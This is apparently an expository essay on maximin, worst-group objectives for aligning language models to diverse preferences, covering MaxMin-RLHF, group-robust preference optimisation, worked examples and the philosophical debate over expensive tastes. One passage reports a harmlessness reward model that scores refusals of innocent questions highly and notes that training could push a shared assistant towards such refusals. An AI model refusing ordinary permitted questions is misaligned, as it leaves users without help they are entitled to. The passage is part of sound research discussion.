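# Expensive tastes and extreme groups under maximin alignment objectives

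## What worst-group objectives maximise and how they are trained

After training a large language model on text, developers train it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it. In much of this further training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is adjusted to make the preferred kind more likely. But people disagree about which answers are better, so a developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine their judgements. The usual procedure amounts to a weighted average in which larger groups count for more. A maximin objective, or worst-group objective, instead trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it satisfies least. Researchers proposed it to protect minorities. The main objection is that it also gives great influence to groups whose wishes are odd, harmful or unusually hard to satisfy. Economists and philosophers have argued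 over this problem since the 1970s under the name "expensive tastes".

### Training on comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and training on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert sees its main effect in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify, which is also where people differ most.

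Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1) + \exp r(x,y_2)}$$

The probability of choosing one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% choose the first response, and a gap of 2.2 means that 90% do. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons give information only about the gaps between scores, not their absolute levels.

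The last step adjusts the policy, the rule (possibly random) by which the model chooses its responses. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to move the policy towards strange responses that the reward model overrates.

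### Why pooled training favours the majority

This procedure does not record who made each comparison. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that fitting a single reward model to everyone's choices amounts to fitting it to the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also proved a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and a minority group's own reward. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive.

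For example, suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer B nine times in ten. The pooled probability of preferring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the reward model scores A about 1.05 above B for everybody, although the minority's own preferences would put B about 2.2 above A. The policy step then enlarges the majority's lead. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.25, the best policy gives A about 98.5% of the time and B, which the minority usually prefers, once in sixty or seventy responses.

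Chakraborty and colleagues measured the first half of this process with two groups of simulated users. One group wanted answers suited to an elementary school pupil, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, that accuracy fell to 42%, which is below chance.

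*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, given unlimited data and a reward model free to assign any score, pooling ranks responses as the Borda count does in voting theory, which is not quite majority rule. Each response is ranked by how often a randomly drawn person would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Many developers, however, reduce each comparison to a majority vote before they fit the reward model. The ranking then depends only on how many pairwise contests a response wins, so a minority of 49% in a contest has no more influence than a minority of 1%.

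### The maximin rule and its first use

The alternative begins by giving each group a number of its own. Group utility measures how well a policy satisfies a group, and in practice it is the average score that the policy's responses get from a reward model fitted to that group's comparisons alone. Writing $r_u$ for the reward model of group $u$, the maximin objective chooses the policy that maximises

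$$\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If each group's scores for A and B are centred on zero, any policy that gives A more than half the time leaves the minority below zero, and any policy that gives B more than half the time leaves the majority below zero. The maximin policy therefore gives each answer half the time. It would do the same if the groups were split 99 to 1, because the formula does not include group size. Centring the scores is a choice, since comparisons do not fix a common zero point. MaxMin-RLHF compares the outputs of its separate reward models without adjusting them.

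The rule is much older than language models. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, but only after a society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a simpler related rule that applies directly to utilities and selects the option whose worst-off person does best. Chakraborty and colleagues take this egalitarian rule, which does not include Rawls's prior conditions, from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

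Its early use with language models came from a DeepMind team. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 candidate consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft. A welfare function then combined the predictions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to pick one statement:

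$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain average, which the team used for its main model. As $\alpha$ grows, low values count for more. In the limit, which the team called Rawlsian, only the most dissenting member's agreement matters.

In a separate experiment, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference. In the only comparison distinguishable from chance, statements chosen to maximise the average scored higher on the minimum than statements chosen to maximise the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the averaging version already raised the dissenters' agreement, so the rules tended to favour similar outcomes. This was likely because the drafts were all attempts at consensus and the researchers had removed questions they thought would draw out extremist views. Averaging and maximin favour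 different statements only where pleasing the dissenter makes the others less satisfied, and this experiment had few such cases.

### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

Bakker and colleagues used the rule to choose among finished drafts, whereas MaxMin-RLHF builds it into training. Developers seldom know which annotators belong together, so the procedure first groups them with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that makes that person's recorded choices most probable. It then refits each reward model to its annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the larger of the two language experiments, every simulated user was in the correct cluster after the fourth round.

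This sorting needs several comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is too few because a population in which everybody is indifferent produces the same totals as one split evenly between two camps with strong, opposing preferences. A maximin objective should treat these populations very differently, even though their totals are the same. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them.

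Once the reward models are in place, the algorithm trains the policy in a loop. It computes each cluster's utility under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, to raise that cluster's reward, minus the usual penalty. After each update it recomputes the utilities, and if a different cluster is now worst off, the next update aims to raise that cluster's reward instead.

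Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. The two preferences were compatible, so neither group had to give anything up.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following written instructions about what each group liked, and also judged the results on 50 test prompts. The table gives win rates, which are the percentage of comparisons in which the judge, applying the group's preference, favoured the newly trained model over the original Tulu2-7B. In the last column, the first group of each pair outnumbers the second ten to one.

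| Group and what it wanted | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a school pupil | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| Only for a PhD student | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| Concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| Very informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Friendly and witty | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

In the last pair, for instance, MaxMin-RLHF reached 57.78 and 55.56, against 56.00 and 45.00 for pooled training at ten to one. The minorities clearly gained, but part of the gain has nothing to do with maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users in their clustering step as evenly split, and the middle column shows that pooled training on an even split produces between just under half and four fifths of the minorities' gain. With 50 prompts, one prompt shifts a win rate by about two points, so the small differences in the majority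 rows mean little.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the GPT-2 test with smaller and smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20% before the two groups come near parity. In a variant of the test, the minority's score fell from 0.673 at a 20% share to 0.590 at 1%, where training on the group's true preferences would have given 0.808. The score falls because a reward model trained on few comparisons estimates its group's preferences poorly, and the policy is then trained on that poor estimate. Group size therefore affects the result through the data, even though the formula leaves it out. This puts some limit on what a tiny group could obtain, at least until it supplies more comparisons. Their own method, which uses everybody's data to learn the traits that groups have in common, raised the score at 1% to 0.687.

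None of these experiments directly tests the objection. The least accommodating group in any of them wanted answers "in an unfriendly manner". No group held extreme views or wanted anything harmful, and none misreported its preferences, since the simulated annotators followed their instructions. At a ten-to-one ratio, MaxMin-RLHF scored higher than pooled training for all six groups in the table, so the tests never included a case where satisfying the minority made the majority much worse off.

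### Highest loss instead of lowest reward

A second line of work looks similar and protects a different group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model and adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons. Its training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the policy, measured against the reference model, fails to favour the responses that people chose over the ones they rejected. Writing $\mathcal{D}_g$ for the comparisons of group $g$, the robust version seeks the policy that achieves

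$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Each group has a weight that rises with its accumulated loss and determines how strongly its comparisons influence the policy. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The weights of the two countries with the worst initial results rose during training, and the worst country's loss and accuracy ended up better than under the ordinary method. The researchers grant that the objective may be too conservative and offer a version that mixes it with the average.

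High loss and low reward can pick out different groups. Loss measures how poorly the model fits a group's recorded choices. A group with clear and predictable wishes can have a low loss even when a shared model could satisfy those wishes only by making others much worse off, while a group with erratic choices has a high loss under any policy. The prompts in this method also name the group, so the model can learn to answer an Egyptian and a Japanese respondent differently. The groups therefore need not compete for one answer, as they do in MaxMin-RLHF.

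The method shares its initials, GRPO, with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm in which "group" means a batch of responses to one prompt. That algorithm does not protect minorities, and Wang and Peters (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that it biases learning towards dominant preferences because it scales rewards as if all users were interchangeable.

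Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply worst-case training to the trade-offs that a user might request, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. An adversarial component keeps shifting the training examples towards the trade-offs that the current policy handles worst. Here too, the user's preference appears in the prompt. The objection applies most strongly to MaxMin-RLHF, which gives everybody the same policy.

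### The objection

A maximin objective depends on the lowest group utility, whatever the reason it is low. A group may score low because pooled training has neglected it, which is the case the designers had in mind. But it may also score low because it has an expensive taste, meaning a preference that needs more resources, or larger losses to others, to reach an ordinary level of satisfaction. It may want answers that would harm other people, or its members may have reported more dissatisfaction than they feel. In every case, training moves the shared policy towards the group until another group becomes the worst off, however few people the first group contains and however much the rest lose. If so, the groups that are hardest to please have the most influence on the policy, far more than their share of the population would suggest, and every group has a reason to appear hard to please.

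## How the hardest group to satisfy comes to decide the outcome

Every policy that maximin selects also maximises some weighted average of the groups' utilities, even though the maximin formula contains no weights. The weights measure how much influence each group has. They do not depend on group size, and a group that is not among the worst off can have a weight of zero.

### The weights behind a maximin policy

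We write $u_g(\pi)$ for the utility of group $g$ under policy $\pi$, and leave out the KL penalty for now. Policies can be random, so a developer can mix any two by following the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. Each group's utility under the mixture is the average of its utilities under the two policies, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$.

The lowest number in a list is also the lowest weighted average of that list, since the way to make a weighted average as low as possible is to put all the weight on the lowest entry. If $w$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that add up to one, then

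$$\max_\pi \min_g u_g(\pi) = \max_\pi \min_w \sum_g w_g u_g(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_g w_g u_g(\pi)$$

The second equality is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which relies on mixing. On the right-hand side, an imaginary opponent picks the weights that minimize the best attainable average, and the developer then picks the best policy for those weights.

Call the opponent's weights $w^*$ and the maximin policy $\pi^*$. An average is never lower than its lowest entry, and no policy does better than the best one, so

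$$\min_g u_g(\pi^*) \le \sum_g w^*_g u_g(\pi^*) \le \max_\pi \sum_g w^*_g u_g(\pi)$$

The two ends of this line are equal by the previous formula, so the middle term equals both. Because it equals the right end, $\pi^*$ maximises the average with weights $w^*$. Because it also equals the left end, $w^*$ gives no weight to any group above the minimum, so the groups tied for worst share all the weight. The entries of $w^*$ are effective weights, meaning the weights for which maximising a weighted average would lead to the same policy.

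Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result for systems that learn from several reward signals at once. One of their examples, with the signals treated as two groups, shows why randomness matters. Three possible responses are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to the groups. If the system must always give the same response, the third is best for the worst-off group, with a minimum of 1. But a coin toss between the first two gives each group 1.5 on average. No set of weights on the groups selects the third response, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 1.5. Language models sample their answers, so they can randomize in this way.

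The example also contains a trap. The effective weights are one half each, but with those weights, always giving the first response is just as good as the coin toss, and it leaves the second group with nothing. A developer who knew the right weights and trained on the weighted average could end up there. Park and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a small bonus for randomness. In MaxMin-RLHF, the KL penalty has the same effect, because it leaves exactly one best policy for any set of weights:

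$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_g w^*_g\, r_g(x,y)\Big)$$

The maximin policy is the same one that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce from a single reward model whose score is a weighted average of the groups' scores. The weights do not depend on how many people each group contains.

Each update in MaxMin-RLHF targets only the lowest-scoring group. In an idealised version of the training loop, with small steps and exact estimates, the share of updates that a group receives approaches its effective weight. A group that scores lowest throughout training receives every update.

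In an ordinary weighted average, the weights are set in advance and stay the same whatever the options are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem about such averages that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then those preferences must amount to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Maximin weights, by contrast, depend on the options, so the same group can have no weight on one set of questions and all of it on another.

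### A group of 5 per cent

Suppose that group A contains 95% of the users and group E the other 5%. A model can give response a or response b to some common kind of question. Group A values a at 0.9 and b at 0.5, while group E values a at 0.1 and b at 0.4. (The numbers take for granted that 0.4 for one group means the same as 0.4 for the other.) If the model gives a with probability $p$, the utilities are

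$$u_A = 0.5 + 0.4p \qquad\qquad u_E = 0.4 - 0.3p$$

Group E is worse off than group A for every value of $p$, so maximising the minimum means maximising $u_E$. The best choice is therefore $p = 0$, where the model always gives b. Group E's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.4, group A's falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the average over all users falls from 0.86 to 0.495. In a population of 100, the members of A lose 38 units of utility in total, and the members of E gain 1.5.

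How much weight would E need in an ordinary average to get this result? If switching to E's preferred response costs the other group $L$ and gains E an amount $G$, a weighted average favours the switch once E's weight reaches

$$w_E = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Here the threshold is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, more than eleven times E's share of the population. The opponent in the derivation puts 100% of the weight on E, since E alone is worst off, but any weight above 57% selects the same policy. The threshold rises as the others lose more and falls as E gains more. If b were worth only 0.11 to E, E would gain 0.01 from the switch and A would still lose 0.4, which would raise the threshold to 98%. The switch would still be the maximin choice.

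The KL penalty makes the outcome less extreme. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the two responses equally often, maximin training produces response b about 95% of the time, whereas training on the population average would produce response a about 97% of the time. If the reference model already gives response a 99% of the time, the maximin policy still gives it 83% of the time. But this protection depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$. Halving it to 0.05 with the same reference model reduces response a to 20%.

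The result depends just as much on how many clusters of annotators the developer chooses. With a single cluster, the lowest group utility is the population average, and the model gives a. With two, the model gives b if the algorithm separates A from E correctly, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### How much the leverage costs

Now suppose that E values b at 0.8, much more than before, which makes E easier to satisfy. The groups' utilities are equal when the model gives response a 27% of the time, and any move away from that point lowers one of them, so this mixture is the maximin policy. E now gets its preferred response 73% of the time, whereas it got that response every time when it was harder to satisfy. E had more influence when it gained 0.3 from getting its preferred response than it does now, when it would gain 0.7.

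Alternatively, if we keep the original numbers and add a third response, c, which A values at 0.8 and E at 0.7, maximin selects c every time. This response is the best available for E and nearly the best for A.

| Version of the example | Maximin policy | Utility of A | Utility of E | Average | Weight E needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E values b at 0.4 | always b | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.495 | 57% |
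| E values b at 0.8 | a 27%, b 73% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 36% |
| c is available | always c | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.795 | 14% |

Always giving *a* would produce an average of 0.86 in all three versions. Maximin lowers that average by 0.065 when the compromise is available, compared with 0.365 when it isn't, and E ends up much better off than in the first version. E still decides the outcome because it is still the only group at the minimum, but the others lose little because they like E's first choice nearly as much as their own.

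The published tests of MaxMin-RLHF resemble the last row. In the earlier ten-to-one comparison, the majority did no worse under maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained pooled models on two-to-one and six-to-one mixtures, where the majority sometimes did slightly better under pooling. The largest difference, for users who wanted concise answers, was about one percentage point in the win rate, which could easily be due to chance. The minorities in the same comparisons gained 4 to 16 points from maximin.

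A developer can check in advance how much two sets of wishes conflict by scoring the same responses with both reward models. Lee and colleagues did this for pairs of objectives and found that reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two responses in the same order only 26% of the time, whereas unrelated models would do so half the time. The figure was 36% to 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for brevity and faithfulness in summaries. If one group cared only about harmlessness and another only about helpfulness, they would disagree about most pairs of responses, and a response like c would be harder to find.

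### The same algebra read two ways

Lee and colleagues prove a lemma that states the general case. They divide the trade-offs that users might request into an easy region and a hard region, which has a share $\varepsilon$ of the total. They then compare two policies. The robust policy gives utility $u$ in the easy region and $v$ in the hard one, where $v$ is no higher than $u$. The other policy gives $\Delta$ more in the easy region and $\Delta$ less in the hard one. The second policy's advantage on average is

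$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$$

while its minimum is lower by $\Delta$. Whenever the hard region makes up less than half of the total, averaging therefore selects the second policy and maximin the robust one.

The researchers reasonably present the lemma "Expectation can ignore a hard preference region" as a failure of averaging, which lets a policy improve results for most requests by sacrificing a few. But the lemma holds equally well if each region is a group of people, and the same algebra then shows how much protecting the small group lowers the average. Maximin lowers the average by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$ to raise a share $\varepsilon$ of the population by $\Delta$. At 20% the loss is $0.6\Delta$, at 5% it is $0.9\Delta$, and at 1% it is $0.98\Delta$. The average loss grows as the group shrinks because fewer people gain and more people lose.

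The lemma assumes that each person who loses gives up as much as each person who gains receives, but maximin does not require this. If the others lose $L$ each and the hard group gains $G$ each, the average falls by $(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon G$. With the original numbers for A and E, this is 0.38 − 0.015 = 0.365, as before. The exchange is an improvement under maximin for any positive $G$, provided that $L$ does not push the others below the hard group's new level. The better off the others are at the start, the more they can lose before maximin limits their losses.

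The algebra does not depend on why the region is hard to satisfy, so it applies equally to a neglected group and to one with an expensive taste. A preference can also be hard to satisfy without being extreme. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the model scored well on requests for a single objective and worst on requests for a blend of conflicting objectives. For example, it can easily meet a request for pure harmlessness by refusing to answer. Because the model adapts its answers to each user's request, that refusal does not affect other users, whereas a single shared policy would impose it on everyone. The training method used by Lee and colleagues also limits how far the adversary can concentrate on a single preference.

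### Small groups and poor estimates

A group as small as E might get much less than these calculations suggest, because its share is well below the roughly 20% that MaxMin-RLHF needed in tests by Mukherjee and colleagues. They relate this threshold to a known bound on the error in estimating a group's rewards. For a reward model that scores responses by adding up weighted features, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has a bound about four and a half times as large as one that supplies 20%.

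Their second experiment comes closer to a real conflict than the film reviews did. It used school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics. Both simulated groups based 20% of their score on correctness. The majority based the other 80% on brevity, and the minority based it on long explanations that use questions to lead the reader through the problem. The table shows the minority's average score for different shares of the data. Maximin training on the groups' true preferences, rather than estimates of them, gave the minority 0.415.

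| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

MaxMin-RLHF reached about three quarters of the attainable score at group shares of 15% and 20%, and a third of it at 5%. The scores do not rise steadily with the share, so 20% is only a rough threshold. SharedRep-RLHF, the method proposed in the paper reporting these scores, did better than MaxMin-RLHF for the smallest groups and worse for the two largest.

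Poor reward estimates for the minority reduce its control over the policy without returning that control to the majority. Suppose the reward model for E wrongly gives 0.45 to a response d, which E really values at 0.1 and A at 0.5. Maximin training would select d. Group A would lose as much as it did under b, and E would gain nothing. Mukherjee and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF as suboptimal for both groups when the data are this unbalanced. They also calculate that maximin needs extra comparisons to identify which group is worst off, and that the number grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of a measure of how distinct the worst-off group is from the next. Halving that measure means about sixteen times as many comparisons.

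Real reward models make errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that a widely used harmlessness model gave high scores for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, held out of training, penalised the same refusals. If a developer used the first model to represent a cautious minority, and that minority had the lowest utility, training would push everyone's assistant towards refusing such questions.

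The 20% threshold does little to weaken the objection, because developers who want to protect minorities have good reason to collect more data from them or use methods like SharedRep-RLHF. Either step brings a small group closer to the full influence that the formula gives it.

### The case for letting the worst-off group decide

A defender of maximin can accept all of this and reply that the rule is meant to give E this leverage. Suppose the members of E are blind, response a answers a question with a chart, and response b describes the same information in words. Most users prefer the chart because it is quicker. Many people would think the model should give b anyway, and with the original numbers maximin chooses b.

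Averaging would favor a over b, however strongly the members of E felt. The majority's losses from switching to b would lower the population average by 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Even if a were the worst possible outcome for E, at 0, and b the best, at 1, E's gains would raise the average by only 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaging always favors the majority over a group of 5% when the majority would lose more than about 0.053 per person. To protect such a group in cases like this one, a rule has to give it more weight than its share of the population.

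*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this disadvantage begins with the training objective, and that corrections after deployment treat only the symptoms. It proposes keeping the groups' preferences separate when fitting reward models. This supports the first step of MaxMin-RLHF, giving each group its own utility, but leaves open how to combine the utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a reason for the second step, maximizing the lowest utility, by treating maximin as a special case of a bound on harm. If a developer promises that no group's utility will fall below a certain level, and sets that level as high as any policy can guarantee, the result is maximin.

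Some evidence suggests that people also choose this way themselves. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked online participants in the United States to pick one drink for two hotel guests to share. A table listed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one question, the two guests' scores were 3 and 4 for the first drink, 5 and 8 for the second, 4 and 11 for the third, and 12 and 2 for the fourth. Maximin selects the second drink, maximizing the total selects the third, minimizing the difference selects the first, and maximizing the happiest guest's enjoyment selects the fourth. Each participant answered 20 such questions, and the researchers estimated which of the four rules best fitted that person's choices.

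Maximin was the best fit for 83% of participants in the basic version. When a robot was to serve the drink, maximin was the best fit for 63% and the highest total for only 17%. In a third version, participants imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which, and maximin fell to 48%. With about 35 people in each version, the differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers note that the third version may be closest to real life, where most people are subject to such decisions.

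Participants also seemed to see the value of mixing drinks. When they served two drinks in a row from the same table, choosing the maximin drink twice would give the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the third and fourth drinks once each would give them 16 and 13, which raises the lower total from 10 to 13. For 87% of participants, the combined choices fitted maximin over the running total, although the individual choices fitted it less well.

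This evidence covers only part of what a defender needs. Multiplying the numbers for A and E by ten would give a question much like those in the experiment, with one response worth 9 and 1 and the other worth 5 and 4. A participant following maximin would pick the second, which would lower the average from 5 to 4.5. But every question involved only two guests, so nobody had to decide whether nineteen people should each give up 4 so that a twentieth could gain 3. Gates and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings hold for larger groups. They also kept the choices close and left more extreme trade-offs for later work.

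The experiment did not specify why a guest enjoyed one drink and not another, and an older study suggests that the reason matters. In a 1984 study described by Gates and colleagues, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82% of participants chose the maximin division. That fell to 28% when the recipients differed only in their tastes, while 35% chose the division with the highest total. Gates and colleagues suggest that their own participants favoured maximin more because a shared drink can please both guests, whereas only one person can have a given piece of fruit. People share a language model as the guests share a drink, but when no response like c exists, what one group gains from the model another group loses.

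## The expensive-tastes argument and its critics

The participants in the fruit experiment treated needs and tastes differently. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that is fair and what could justify it. They mostly discuss dividing money and goods, and equality rather than maximin. Equality and maximin conflict only when a less equal arrangement leaves the worst off with at least as much. Both give priority to whoever has least, so both depend on how we measure what people have.

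### Arrow's challenge and Rawls's answer

Rawls measures people's positions by an index of what he calls primary goods, not by how satisfied they are. Primary goods are basic liberties, free choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. People need these things whatever else they want from life. In his theory, the least advantaged are those with the lowest index over a complete life.

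In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that equal shares of primary goods can leave people very unequal. One person is content with plain food, while another is miserable without plovers' eggs and old claret. If they have the same income, Rawls has to count them as equally well off. Arrow also pointed out that a sick person on an average income may be much worse off than a healthy one. Comparing people by utility instead of income can account for both differences.

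Rawls answered the objection in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay published in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He sets aside the medical half of the objection by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range, and suggests that harder cases may need something like Sen's index of basic capabilities, which looks at what people are able to do. He rejects the half about tastes, arguing that adults have some part in forming their preferences and that people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect. He argues that it would be unfair to give these people less to spare others the results of their own "lack of foresight or self-discipline".

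This answer rests on a division of responsibility. Society must secure everyone's liberties and opportunities and a fair share of the other primary goods, and individuals must fit their aims to that share. A strong desire creates no claim on anyone else, just as one person's strong religious conviction is no reason to restrict another's worship. Rawls adds that the arrangement is reasonable only if people can revise their aims, the public has a workable way to compare shares, and people accept this view of themselves as responsible for their aims.

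Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, finds it hard to reconcile holding people fully responsible for their expensive tastes with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls refuses to reward effort because the willingness to make it depends partly on natural ability and circumstances, and nobody can separate that part from the rest. Cohen asks why partial responsibility for an expensive taste should bring the full penalty when partial responsibility for effort earns no reward.

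Even so, Rawls's answer matters for anyone who invokes him to defend maximin. MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by utility rather than by Rawls's index of primary goods. Arrow's epicure counts as worse off by utility but not by that index, which is partly why Rawls chose the index.

### Strength and urgency

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) looked for a reason that does not depend on blaming the epicure. He called a standard for comparing people's gains and losses subjective if it rests solely on their own preferences, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards give a poor account of which claims are morally urgent.

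His best-known example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than food, but it does not follow that strangers have as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him eat, even if both would take the same effort and resources. The strength of a preference depends on what the person would give up for it, while its urgency, meaning its weight as a claim on other people, depends on what the preference is for.

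Scanlon considered and rejected the idea that choice explains the difference. He thought other people's reasons for helping to satisfy an intense interest were the same whether it began with a decision to take up some activity or grew out of chance encounters. In his view, such an interest is objectively peripheral, however central it has become to the person, because that person might never have developed it.

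Cohen disputes both parts of this. Suppose two people have the same expensive interest, and neither can now get rid of it. One took it up knowing what it would cost, while the other acquired it unknowingly or when it was cheap. Cohen thinks we owe the second person more as a matter of justice, though we might help either out of charity. He also gives religion as an example of an interest that many people lack but that still grounds urgent claims. Scanlon had replied that "religion or something like it" has a central place in everyone's life, but Cohen cannot find anything relevantly similar to religion in every normal life.

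An objective standard would prevent people from gaining priority just by wanting things intensely. But somebody has to decide which interests are urgent, and a minority could easily do badly if its deepest concerns are unfamiliar to the people deciding. Scanlon himself admits that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and may be circular. Rawls regards his index of primary goods as close to one of Scanlon's suggestions, that people construct a standard of urgency because their preferences differ and they need to settle claims.

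### Dworkin's argument

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) made expensive tastes the test case for a general theory. He begins with a wealthy man writing a will for his five children: one is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to go into politics, one is a poet with few needs, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. To give them equal welfare, he must leave them unequal amounts. A larger share seems right for the blind child and wrong for the playboy, with the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

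Equality of welfare is the view that resources should move between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. Some philosophers take welfare to be enjoyment, and others take it to be success in getting what one wants. Dworkin's argument works in much the same way for both. His central character, Louis, deliberately educates himself into a taste for old claret and plovers' eggs. The argument then has five steps:

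1. Under equality of welfare, someone whose welfare is below other people's has a claim to more resources.
2. Louis now needs more resources than others to reach an ordinary level of welfare, so equality of welfare gives him a claim to more.
3. But Louis has no such claim.
4. The only good explanation is that he already has his fair share, where what counts as fair does not depend on welfare.
5. Egalitarians should therefore equalise resources.

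This argument is about fairness and does not depend on whether paying Louis would encourage other people to acquire expensive tastes, which is a further problem.

Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, uses a numerical example to show what is at stake in the second step. Steve and Harry have £10 each. A hamburger costs £2 and a steak £10. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, while Harry gets 10 from a hamburger and 1 from a steak, so Steve can reach 10 units and Harry 50. The table extends the example to other ways of dividing the £20, assuming that they can buy fractions of a meal and that welfare rises in proportion.

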